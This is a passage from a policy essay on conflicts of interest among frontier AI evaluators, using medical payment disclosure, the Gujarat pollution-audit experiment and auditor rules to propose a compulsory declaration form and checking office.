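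Only about 3% of the patients knew whether their doctor had taken money. Roughly a third of Americans saw doctors who had taken none, so the researchers inferred that patients had lost some trust in these doctors too, though they did not measure this directly. News stories about a few doctors with huge payments may have made patients warier of all doctors.

The comparison also has a weakness. In Minnesota, one of the three states, people could get the state's data only by sending an email, according to Cheng and colleagues. The federal release must therefore have been nearly as new to Minnesotans as to their neighbours, yet trust in the rest of the Midwest fell by 0.61 points relative to Minnesota. Something other than publication may account for part of that relative fall.

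Patients who knew that their doctor had taken no industry payments trusted the doctor 1.56 points more than patients who didn't know either way. Few patients were in that group, and they may have been unusual, but the difference suggests that doctors who take no payments, and AI evaluators without ties, could protect themselves from distrust by saying so.

### The Baselga case

José Baselga was one of the world's leading breast cancer researchers and the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In September 2018 ProPublica and The New York Times compared his journal articles with Open Payments. Nine companies had reported paying him nearly $3.5 million between August 2013 and the end of 2017. About $3 million of it came from the Roche group, which had bought a company he partly owned. He published nearly 180 papers in the same period and declared no industry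 ties in about 60% of them, a share that had reached 87% by 2017.

One of those papers, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported a Roche-sponsored trial of a Roche drug. Baselga declared he had nothing to disclose, while fourteen of his co-authors listed ties to Roche. He had also spoken favourably about two Roche trials that many others found disappointing, without mentioning that Roche had paid him.

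Baselga said the omissions were unintentional and that much of his industry work was public knowledge. He agreed to correct 17 articles but argued that 62 others had needed no declaration because they concerned basic or early-stage research. Sloan Kettering said Baselga had told the hospital about his outside work, but this did not inform readers of his papers.

The journals missed the undisclosed ties even though Baselga was an editor-in-chief of one of them, *Cancer Discovery*, and had been president of the association that publishes it. Authors who hid ties from the association's journals risked a three-year publishing ban, but the association had never imposed one. The editor of another leading journal told the reporters that her journal relied on trust because it lacked the resources to check. Baselga resigned from the hospital within days of the story, and KFF Health News later reported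 that he had given up the editorship under pressure.

Open Payments made the investigation possible, but the data had been public for four years before reporters did the comparison. The register also had a gap that matters for AI. ProPublica explained when Baselga resigned that companies without an approved product do not have to report their payments. One such start-up, Infinity Pharmaceuticals, had paid him nearly $250,000 in cash and stock options for sitting on its board. He declined to say how much such companies had paid him.

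### How often declarations are wrong

Omissions like Baselga's are common, though his payments were unusually large. *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2021) pooled 40 studies that checked doctors' declarations against independent records, mostly Open Payments. Where the records showed a conflict, declarations were incomplete in 81% of articles and for 66% of authors. *Assessing concordance of financial conflicts of interest disclosures with payments' databases* (El-Rayess, Khamis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 27 studies. In the median study, 81% of authors had inaccurate declarations, and 43% had declared none of what the records showed.

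These rates overstate the problem. Many of the undeclared payments were for meals or travel, and undeclared payments made up only about a third of the money. The rates also varied widely between studies, from 8% to 99% for individual authors, and El-Rayess and colleagues rated only three of the 27 studies they reviewed as high quality.

Two recent studies of surgical conferences counted only what they defined as significant conflicts, ignoring trivial payments. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, which covered 2023 and 2024, found that 12% of authors had a significant conflict that they had not disclosed. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* found 12.5%. Both percentages are shares of all authors, most of whom had no significant conflict to disclose. Among those who did, about half had declared nothing (82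 of 165 in the first study and 37 of 73 in the second). In the second study, the authors who declared nothing had received an average of $93,000.

Most doctors who explained an omission said the payment was irrelevant to the work, as Baselga did. Yet in the median study that Taheri and colleagues found, 45% of the undeclared payments were directly or indirectly related to the work. People are poor judges of which of their own ties matter, which is a reason to ask AI evaluators about every tie to a frontier company and have someone else judge which are relevant.

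### The journals' form and the people who review it

Many medical journals use a standard disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors first report support for the work itself, such as funding, materials or help with writing, since they began planning it. They then answer separate questions about the past 36 months, covering grants, royalties, consulting and speaking fees, paid testimony, travel, patents, advisory boards, leadership roles, shares and gifts. A last question covers any other interests, financial or not.

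This list would cover recent consulting, which AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment would miss. But it has no question about promises, so someone bound by an old promise would have to think to report it under the final catch-all question, and might reasonably assume that the 36-month limit exempted them.

The form's main weakness is that usually nobody checks the answers. According to El-Rayess and colleagues, the committee that issues the form does not recommend how to verify them. In a survey they cite, 17% of journals had a verification procedure, and those journals often used it only after a complaint.

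When an institution reviews declarations, the reviewers may have interests of their own. Scientists with US federal research grants report their financial interests to their university, which decides whether there is a conflict and what to do about it. The university also benefits if the research goes ahead. Bruton and Sacco (2017), in *What's it to me?*, tested whether such an interest affects reviewers. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge ten invented cases in which a researcher had a financial conflict. Half the students read that the researchers worked at the students' own university, and the rest read that the researchers worked at a rival in the same state. All had also read about a fictitious scheme under which research money won by their own university would increase their tuition rebates, while money won by other universities would reduce them.

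The students let both the research and the outside funding continue in 44% of cases at their own university and 36% at the rival. But the two groups gave similar ratings of how serious the conflicts were, how unethical the situation was and how likely it was to affect the researcher's objectivity. They apparently recognised the problem equally well but were more lenient about the remedy when they stood to gain.

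The effect is modest, and the participants were students imagining a small rebate, not university officials. Loyalty to their university, rather than money, could also explain it. Still, the experiment illustrates a real difficulty for AI evaluators, who mostly decide for themselves how to handle their staff's conflicts. An organisation with 35 employees and a deadline has a stronger reason than the students did to conclude that its only expert on a subject need not step aside.

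Disclosure also made the students more lenient. They rated the same conflicts as less serious when the researcher had disclosed them (4.04 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale), and let everything continue in 44% of cases instead of 36%. Researchers may deserve some credit for disclosing a financial interest, but disclosure does not reduce it.

### Who holds the other record in AI

Reporters could contradict Baselga because Roche had reported the same payments to the government. Independent records already exist for some of an AI evaluator's ties. Bak-Coleman found past jobs on people's own websites, and former colleagues could confirm them. Brokers and tax authorities have records of listed shares, and a regulator with the right powers could demand those records.

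Exit agreements are harder to check. If a former OpenAI employee falsely denied on a form that they had promised not to criticise the company, usually only OpenAI would have the document that proved otherwise. The same is true of shares in a private company, which aren't traded on a public market and are recorded in the company's own books. Nobody outside could have caught a false answer about either in 2024, and a secrecy clause would have discouraged the few people who knew the truth from mentioning it.

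The company has little reason to correct such an answer, because it benefits when someone who can't criticise it appears to be independent. It could also use its records selectively, revealing the shareholdings of an evaluator whose report it disliked but not anyone else's. Drug companies have to report all their payments, including the ones that look bad, and risk a fine if they don't. No AI company has a comparable duty to report its financial ties with its evaluators.

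A register copied from Open Payments would miss non-disparagement promises, because Open Payments records only money and ownership. If it also copied the exemption for companies without an approved product, it would leave out an AI start-up that had given out valuable shares but released no model. Company records need checking too, because in the studies that El-Rayess and colleagues reviewed, between 23% and 85% of company reporting did not match the authors' own declarations.

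It is therefore safest to collect disclosures from both the evaluator and the company and have somebody compare them. In medicine, that means matching hundreds of thousands of doctors with millions of payments, so it happens mainly when a researcher or journalist takes an interest. Frontier AI has few enough evaluators that one small office could check the disclosures for all of them.

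## Matching each tie to a remedy

The case for compulsory disclosure depends on there being no better remedy that is as easy to carry out, which is true only of some ties. A company can release someone from a non-disparagement promise with a short letter, and an evaluator can stop working on a company while discussing a job there. Neither is much harder than making a declaration. A more ambitious remedy, which researchers have tested on factories in India, is to stop companies from choosing and paying the people who check them.

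### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Plants paid about $480 for an audit that would have cost around $800 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

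Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment on 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool, which the study funded, paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
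3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

At the plants that still chose their own auditors, 93% of the auditors' readings for particulates, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, but when the colleges measured the same pollutant, 41% of their readings were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

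Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the difference was not due to the new system attracting more honest auditors. An AI evaluator's good record under one contract may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave under another.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. Their average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst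 offenders, so other plants had little reason to clean up. An honest report on an AI model will likewise change a company's behaviour only if somebody acts on bad results.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they could not isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argued that higher fees would achieve little without rechecks, because auditors could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plants.

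The rechecks were the hardest part to keep. Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015 but had not begun independent on-site rechecks by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but made no changes.

Everybody in Gujarat already knew who paid the auditors, so the experiment is relevant to disclosure even though it did not test it. That knowledge had not made the auditors honest, and changing their incentives did much more. Knowing who paid had led the regulator to treat most audits as a formality, which was a reasonable response to bad information but left it without good information.

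AI evaluation differs from these audits in ways that would weaken the same reform. A judgement about catastrophic risk is much harder to recheck than a chimney's smoke, which a college can measure again ten days later. Benchmark tests are an exception, since an evaluator can repeat them almost as easily. Gujarat also had more willing auditors than it needed, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Random assignment is of little use if only two organisations are qualified and one of them has a conflict.

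### Cooling-off rules for auditors

Financial auditing has the longest experience with rules about people who move between audit firms and the companies they audit. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the Act, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or a similar officer worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began. The Act also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years.

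Under other American rules, someone who joins an accounting firm from a company may not influence that company's audit for any period when they worked there. Auditors who discuss taking a job with a client must tell their firm, which must take them off the audit and review the work they have already done.

Under these rules, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

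The one-year rule penalises the accounting firm, which loses the client, and leaves the employee free to take the job. That design would suit AI evaluators in California, which voids most contracts that stop people from changing employers. But it could backfire in such a small field, because a company could get rid of a tough evaluator for a year by hiring one of its senior employees.

If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts from auditing, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while someone else leads the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might be a front for the subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. This is a good use of former staff, because they may know exactly where to look for a weakness in a company's security, and the lead auditor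 can decide how much it matters.

Cooling-off periods work only for ties that fade, so they do nothing about permanent promises or unsold shares.

### Pooled funds, clearinghouses and insurance

Several proposals would bring parts of the Gujarat system to AI. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, similar to what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long.

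The fund would stop an assessor from depending on one company's fees, but its assessors would still depend on the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund, which would give companies influence when the rules are written. If contributions are voluntary, a large contributor could also threaten to leave. The non-profit structure is partly meant to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.

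The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes is closer to the Gujarat model. A federal body would accredit auditors, collect an industry fee and assign auditors to audits. Its main weakness is that the fee would be opt-in, so a company expecting a harsh audit could stay out unless a law or its customers required it to take part. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face the same pressure. Whoever controlled the assignments could send a favoured company a lenient auditor, though random assignment would make that harder.

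AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has good reason to assess the risk accurately. But Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurance can easily handle harms that could be systemic and global. Insurers also stop paying at the policy limit, so they have little reason to distinguish a disaster that uses up the whole policy from one ten times worse.

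There is little evidence for choosing among these models. Brundage and colleagues recommended none of them and called for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

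In September 2026, AI companies signed a White House accord committing them to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter standards, but anyone can check her objection by reading the accord.

None of these reforms would remove an evaluator's personal ties. A clearinghouse could randomly assign an OpenAI model to somebody who owns OpenAI shares or has promised never to criticise the company. To avoid this, it would have to know about evaluators' ties before assigning the model. Better ways of choosing and paying evaluators would still need compulsory disclosure, at least to the body that assigns the work.

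### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Compulsory disclosure intrudes on the private lives of evaluators and of relatives who never chose to work in AI. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. An evaluator held to that standard might have to declare a former partner. Giving the details only to an office that checks them would limit the intrusion. The public could be told only that an evaluator has "a close personal relationship with an employee of the developer", and could see the value of shares as a broad range. In a small field, colleagues may still guess who the employee is, which is a reason to ask only about relationships close enough to matter.

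Some experts might leave the field rather than declare their ties. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation, so losing even thirty would weaken the field. But disclosure threatens the supply of experts less than exclusion does, because anyone who declares a tie can stay. It might also reduce the need for stricter rules, since an organisation that knows its employees' ties can take someone off a single project and leave the rest of their work alone. Nobody knows how many people would leave, but a trial with a few organisations would be a cheap way to find out.

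Disclosures can also encourage guilt by association. Curi reported attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. Bak-Coleman remarked on the "oddly consistent style" of many AI Evaluator Forum members' websites. Sharing a philosophy or having similar websites does not give anyone a stake in an AI company. A standard form would help by limiting the questions to contracts, holdings and relationships that involve the companies. If everyone in the field had to complete it, a past job at OpenAI would also seem less scandalous.

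Even a real tie may not show which way someone leans. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI for seven years. According to The Decoder, his auditing institute has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who he says want more accountability. He is calling for cooling-off periods that would restrict people with careers like his, though a critic could call his ties capture by the industry. Readers should know about the money and then judge the argument.

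Better evidence supports another objection, that disclosing a tie can take the place of removing it. In the experiment on university conflicts of interest, students were more willing to let a researcher carry on when the researcher had disclosed a financial interest. AEF-1 also lets an evaluator declare a current job at the developer and continue with the work. The answer is to decide in advance which ties disclosure cannot fix. These should include shares that the holder can sell and ongoing job talks, because an evaluator can easily end such ties or step aside. Compulsory disclosure may also lead people to end ties voluntarily, as many advisers did in the laboratory when they could refuse a conflict.

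Finally, some contracts forbid the disclosure itself. This is a legal problem, and a better-designed form can't solve it.

### When a law can override a secrecy clause

A private contract can't oblige anyone to break the law. If a statute required every evaluator to declare agreements that restrict what they may say about AI companies, it would override any secrecy clause that forbade the declaration. Many clauses already allow disclosures required by law, as OpenAI's did.

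In the United States, Congress can generally apply such a law to contracts already signed. A state often can too, but the Constitution limits its power to interfere with existing contracts, so a court might ask whether the law was a reasonable way to serve an important public purpose. A regulator's rule can have the same force as a statute if the legislature has given the regulator that power.

Some laws permit speech without requiring it. The Speak Out Act of 2022 stops US courts from enforcing certain secrecy and non-disparagement clauses in sexual harassment and assault disputes if the clauses were agreed to before the dispute arose. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. A similar law for AI would let evaluators reveal their exit agreements, but they could still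 choose not to, so a duty to answer would be better.

The duty can be limited to what readers need, which is the company's name, the kind of promise, its date and whether it still applies, and none of the company's technical secrets. The law should also state that a truthful declaration does not breach the agreement, since a company might otherwise argue that revealing the promise harms its reputation. Congress could add such a provision to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June that has a subtitle covering transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

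A law overriding the secrecy clause would let an evaluator disclose a promise never to disparage OpenAI, but the evaluator would still be bound by that promise. To criticise OpenAI safely, the evaluator would need either a release from the promise or a second law that made it unenforceable.

Where no law requires disclosure, the person needs the release before disclosing. The release must cover both the promise and the secrecy clause, be in the form the original contract requires for changes, and expressly allow the person to publish it.

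Companies could avoid most of these problems by publishing a general release that covers all former staff.

### Four people and their remedies

The right combination of remedies depends on whether the tie can end, who has the power to end it, and what the person is supposed to judge. The people in the following examples are invented.

**Ruth is still bound by a non-disparagement promise.** She left OpenAI in early 2024, signed its exit agreement and was never released from the promise. She has no shares. The non-profit she works for is about to compare models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

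Without a law that overrides the secrecy clause, Ruth can't safely tell her employer about the promise. She can decline to certify that she is free to criticise every frontier company, and her employer can put her on other work without asking why. Meanwhile, she should ask OpenAI for a full written release. She has a good chance of getting one, judging by the experience of the former staff who spoke to Kelsey Piper.

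If the law did require disclosure, Ruth would declare the promise to her employer, the checking office and the public. She would still need to stay out of the comparison until OpenAI released her from the promise. Working only on the Anthropic half would not help much, since any praise for Anthropic's model could reflect badly on OpenAI's. Once released, she could return to the work, and her declaration should give the dates when the promise applied. Any earlier report she worked on while bound should carry the same declaration.

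**Callum has equity that he can't yet sell.** He advises a government agency on AI and owns about $2 million of shares in a private AI company. The company may arrange a sale next year, and it decides who can take part.

Callum should tell the agency's ethics staff exactly how much he owns and what control the company has over the sale. The public needs to know the company's name, the range his stake's value falls in, and that he can't sell yet. But disclosure doesn't remove his financial stake or the company's leverage over him, so he also has to stay out of decisions that could noticeably affect the company or its rivals. US officials normally have to do this already, unless an exemption or waiver applies.

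He should also commit in writing to sell everything at the first opportunity. Until then, he could ask the company for a binding promise that nothing he says as an adviser will affect his right to sell. That promise would remove much of the company's leverage over him, but he would still gain if its value rose.

If Callum is the only person who understands a technical question, the agency could let him explain the facts in writing and have somebody without shares check the explanation and make the recommendation. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for audits. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company but let other team members do so if they disclose it, partly because former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice.

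**Joan has only an ordinary confidentiality duty.** She worked on security at Google DeepMind until 2022 and now tests models for an independent evaluator. She has sold her shares and never agreed not to criticize the company.

Joan should publish one sentence that names the company, gives the dates she worked there and says that she may not reveal its private information. Her employer should also know which subjects she worked on. She doesn't need to be released from her duty of confidentiality, because the company has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets and she remains free to criticise its model based on what she finds in her tests.

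She can generally evaluate Google DeepMind's models, but she should hand a question to a colleague if it concerns a system she helped build, or if she knows something private that contradicts what the team is about to publish. She can't give the second reason without hinting at the secret, so her employer should let people step back from individual questions without explaining why, and people should do it often enough that a single instance reveals little.

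Disclosure is the best remedy for someone like Joan. There is little evidence that a past job biases judgement, and excluding her would waste her knowledge.

**Hamid is in job talks with the company he is evaluating.** One of its recruiters messaged him halfway through a three-month assessment.

Hamid should report the message to his employer the same day. If he declines, he can continue with the assessment. A message alone should not disqualify him, because otherwise the company could remove any evaluator by offering them a job. If he wants to hear more, he should stop working on the assessment before he replies. A colleague with no tie to the company should then review everything he has done since the first contact, as an accounting firm would.

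Hamid's employer and the checking office need to know the dates of the job talks and the name of the company. The published report doesn't have to name him, but it should state that one evaluator left the project because of job talks, what that person had worked on, and who reviewed that work. If the talks fail, he should still stay off that company's evaluations for about a year, because he may hope for another offer or resent the rejection. Divestment and release wouldn't help, because he has no shares to sell and no promise to be released from.

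This is the clearest case where disclosure is the wrong main remedy. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, the company offers an evaluator four times his salary. Readers can hardly be expected to know how much to discount a report written with that job in prospect.

### A model declaration

Everyone who works on or supervises an evaluation would complete the form below, and so would officials who advise on frontier AI. They would answer for every frontier AI company, not only the developer under review. Each answer can be "yes", "no" or "I can't answer". The third option means people under a secrecy clause don't have to choose between lying and breaking a contract.

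| Question | What the public sees | What only the checking office sees |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Past work.** Have you worked or consulted for a frontier AI company in the past four years? | Company, role and dates | Contracts and pay |
| **2. Promises.** Have you ever made a promise that still limits your freedom to criticise one, or to reveal an agreement with it? | Company, kind of promise, date and any release | The agreement and the release |
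| **3. Confidentiality.** Do you have to protect a company's private information? | Company, dates, and any right to redact or veto your work | The relevant terms |
| **4. Money.** Do you, your partner or your dependants hold equity in one or receive money from one? | Company, range of value, and whether the holder can sell | Exact amounts and records |
| **5. Future work.** Have you discussed a job with one in the past year? | Company, dates, and whether talks continue | Names and messages |
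| **6. Relationships.** Does your partner, a close relative or a close friend work for one? | Company and "close personal relationship" | The person's name and job |
| **7. Remedies.** What have you done about each tie? | Recusal, sale, release or review by a colleague, with dates | Supporting documents |

The form would end with a signed statement: "These answers are complete to the best of my knowledge, and I will report any change within seven days." Question 2 has no time limit because a promise made in 2019 may still apply. If someone steps aside because of job talks, the published version could give their role instead of their name.

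The public half of these declarations could go in a register. According to a California Assembly analysis, a 2025 California bill would create a public list of AI auditors and hold them to minimum standards of transparency and ethical conduct. The bill would not require anyone to commission an audit, and declarations of this kind would need a stronger law.

A small government office should check the disclosures. It should not evaluate models itself, because it would then be checking its own staff. Until a law creates such an office, evaluators could jointly hire an accounting firm, and companies could agree to answer its questions, but the firm could not override a secrecy clause or force a company to reply.

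The office would send each frontier company the full list of evaluators. For each person, the company would have to say whether they used to work there, have an agreement with the company, own its shares or have discussed a job there. With 300 evaluators and six companies, that would mean 1,800 answers a year, most of them "no tie". The office could also check a random fifth of declarations more closely, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. For 300 evaluators, that would mean examining 60 sets of share records and contracts.

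Mistakes and lies need different treatment. Someone who forgets to disclose a short consulting job should correct the form, and the correction should appear on any report it affects. If the missing tie could have influenced a finding, a person without ties should review that finding before readers rely on it again. The organisation shouldn't withdraw the report automatically, because the finding may still be right.

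An evaluator who lies about a tie should lose access to frontier evaluations for several years, and the office should publish its decision. Knowingly making a false statement to a US federal agency about something important can also be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. "I can't answer" should never count as a false answer, but the evaluator should stay off work involving any company that might be involved until the office resolves the question.

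A company that confirms a false answer should be fined too. The fine should be more than the company would lose by admitting the agreement, and it would have to be large to matter to a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.
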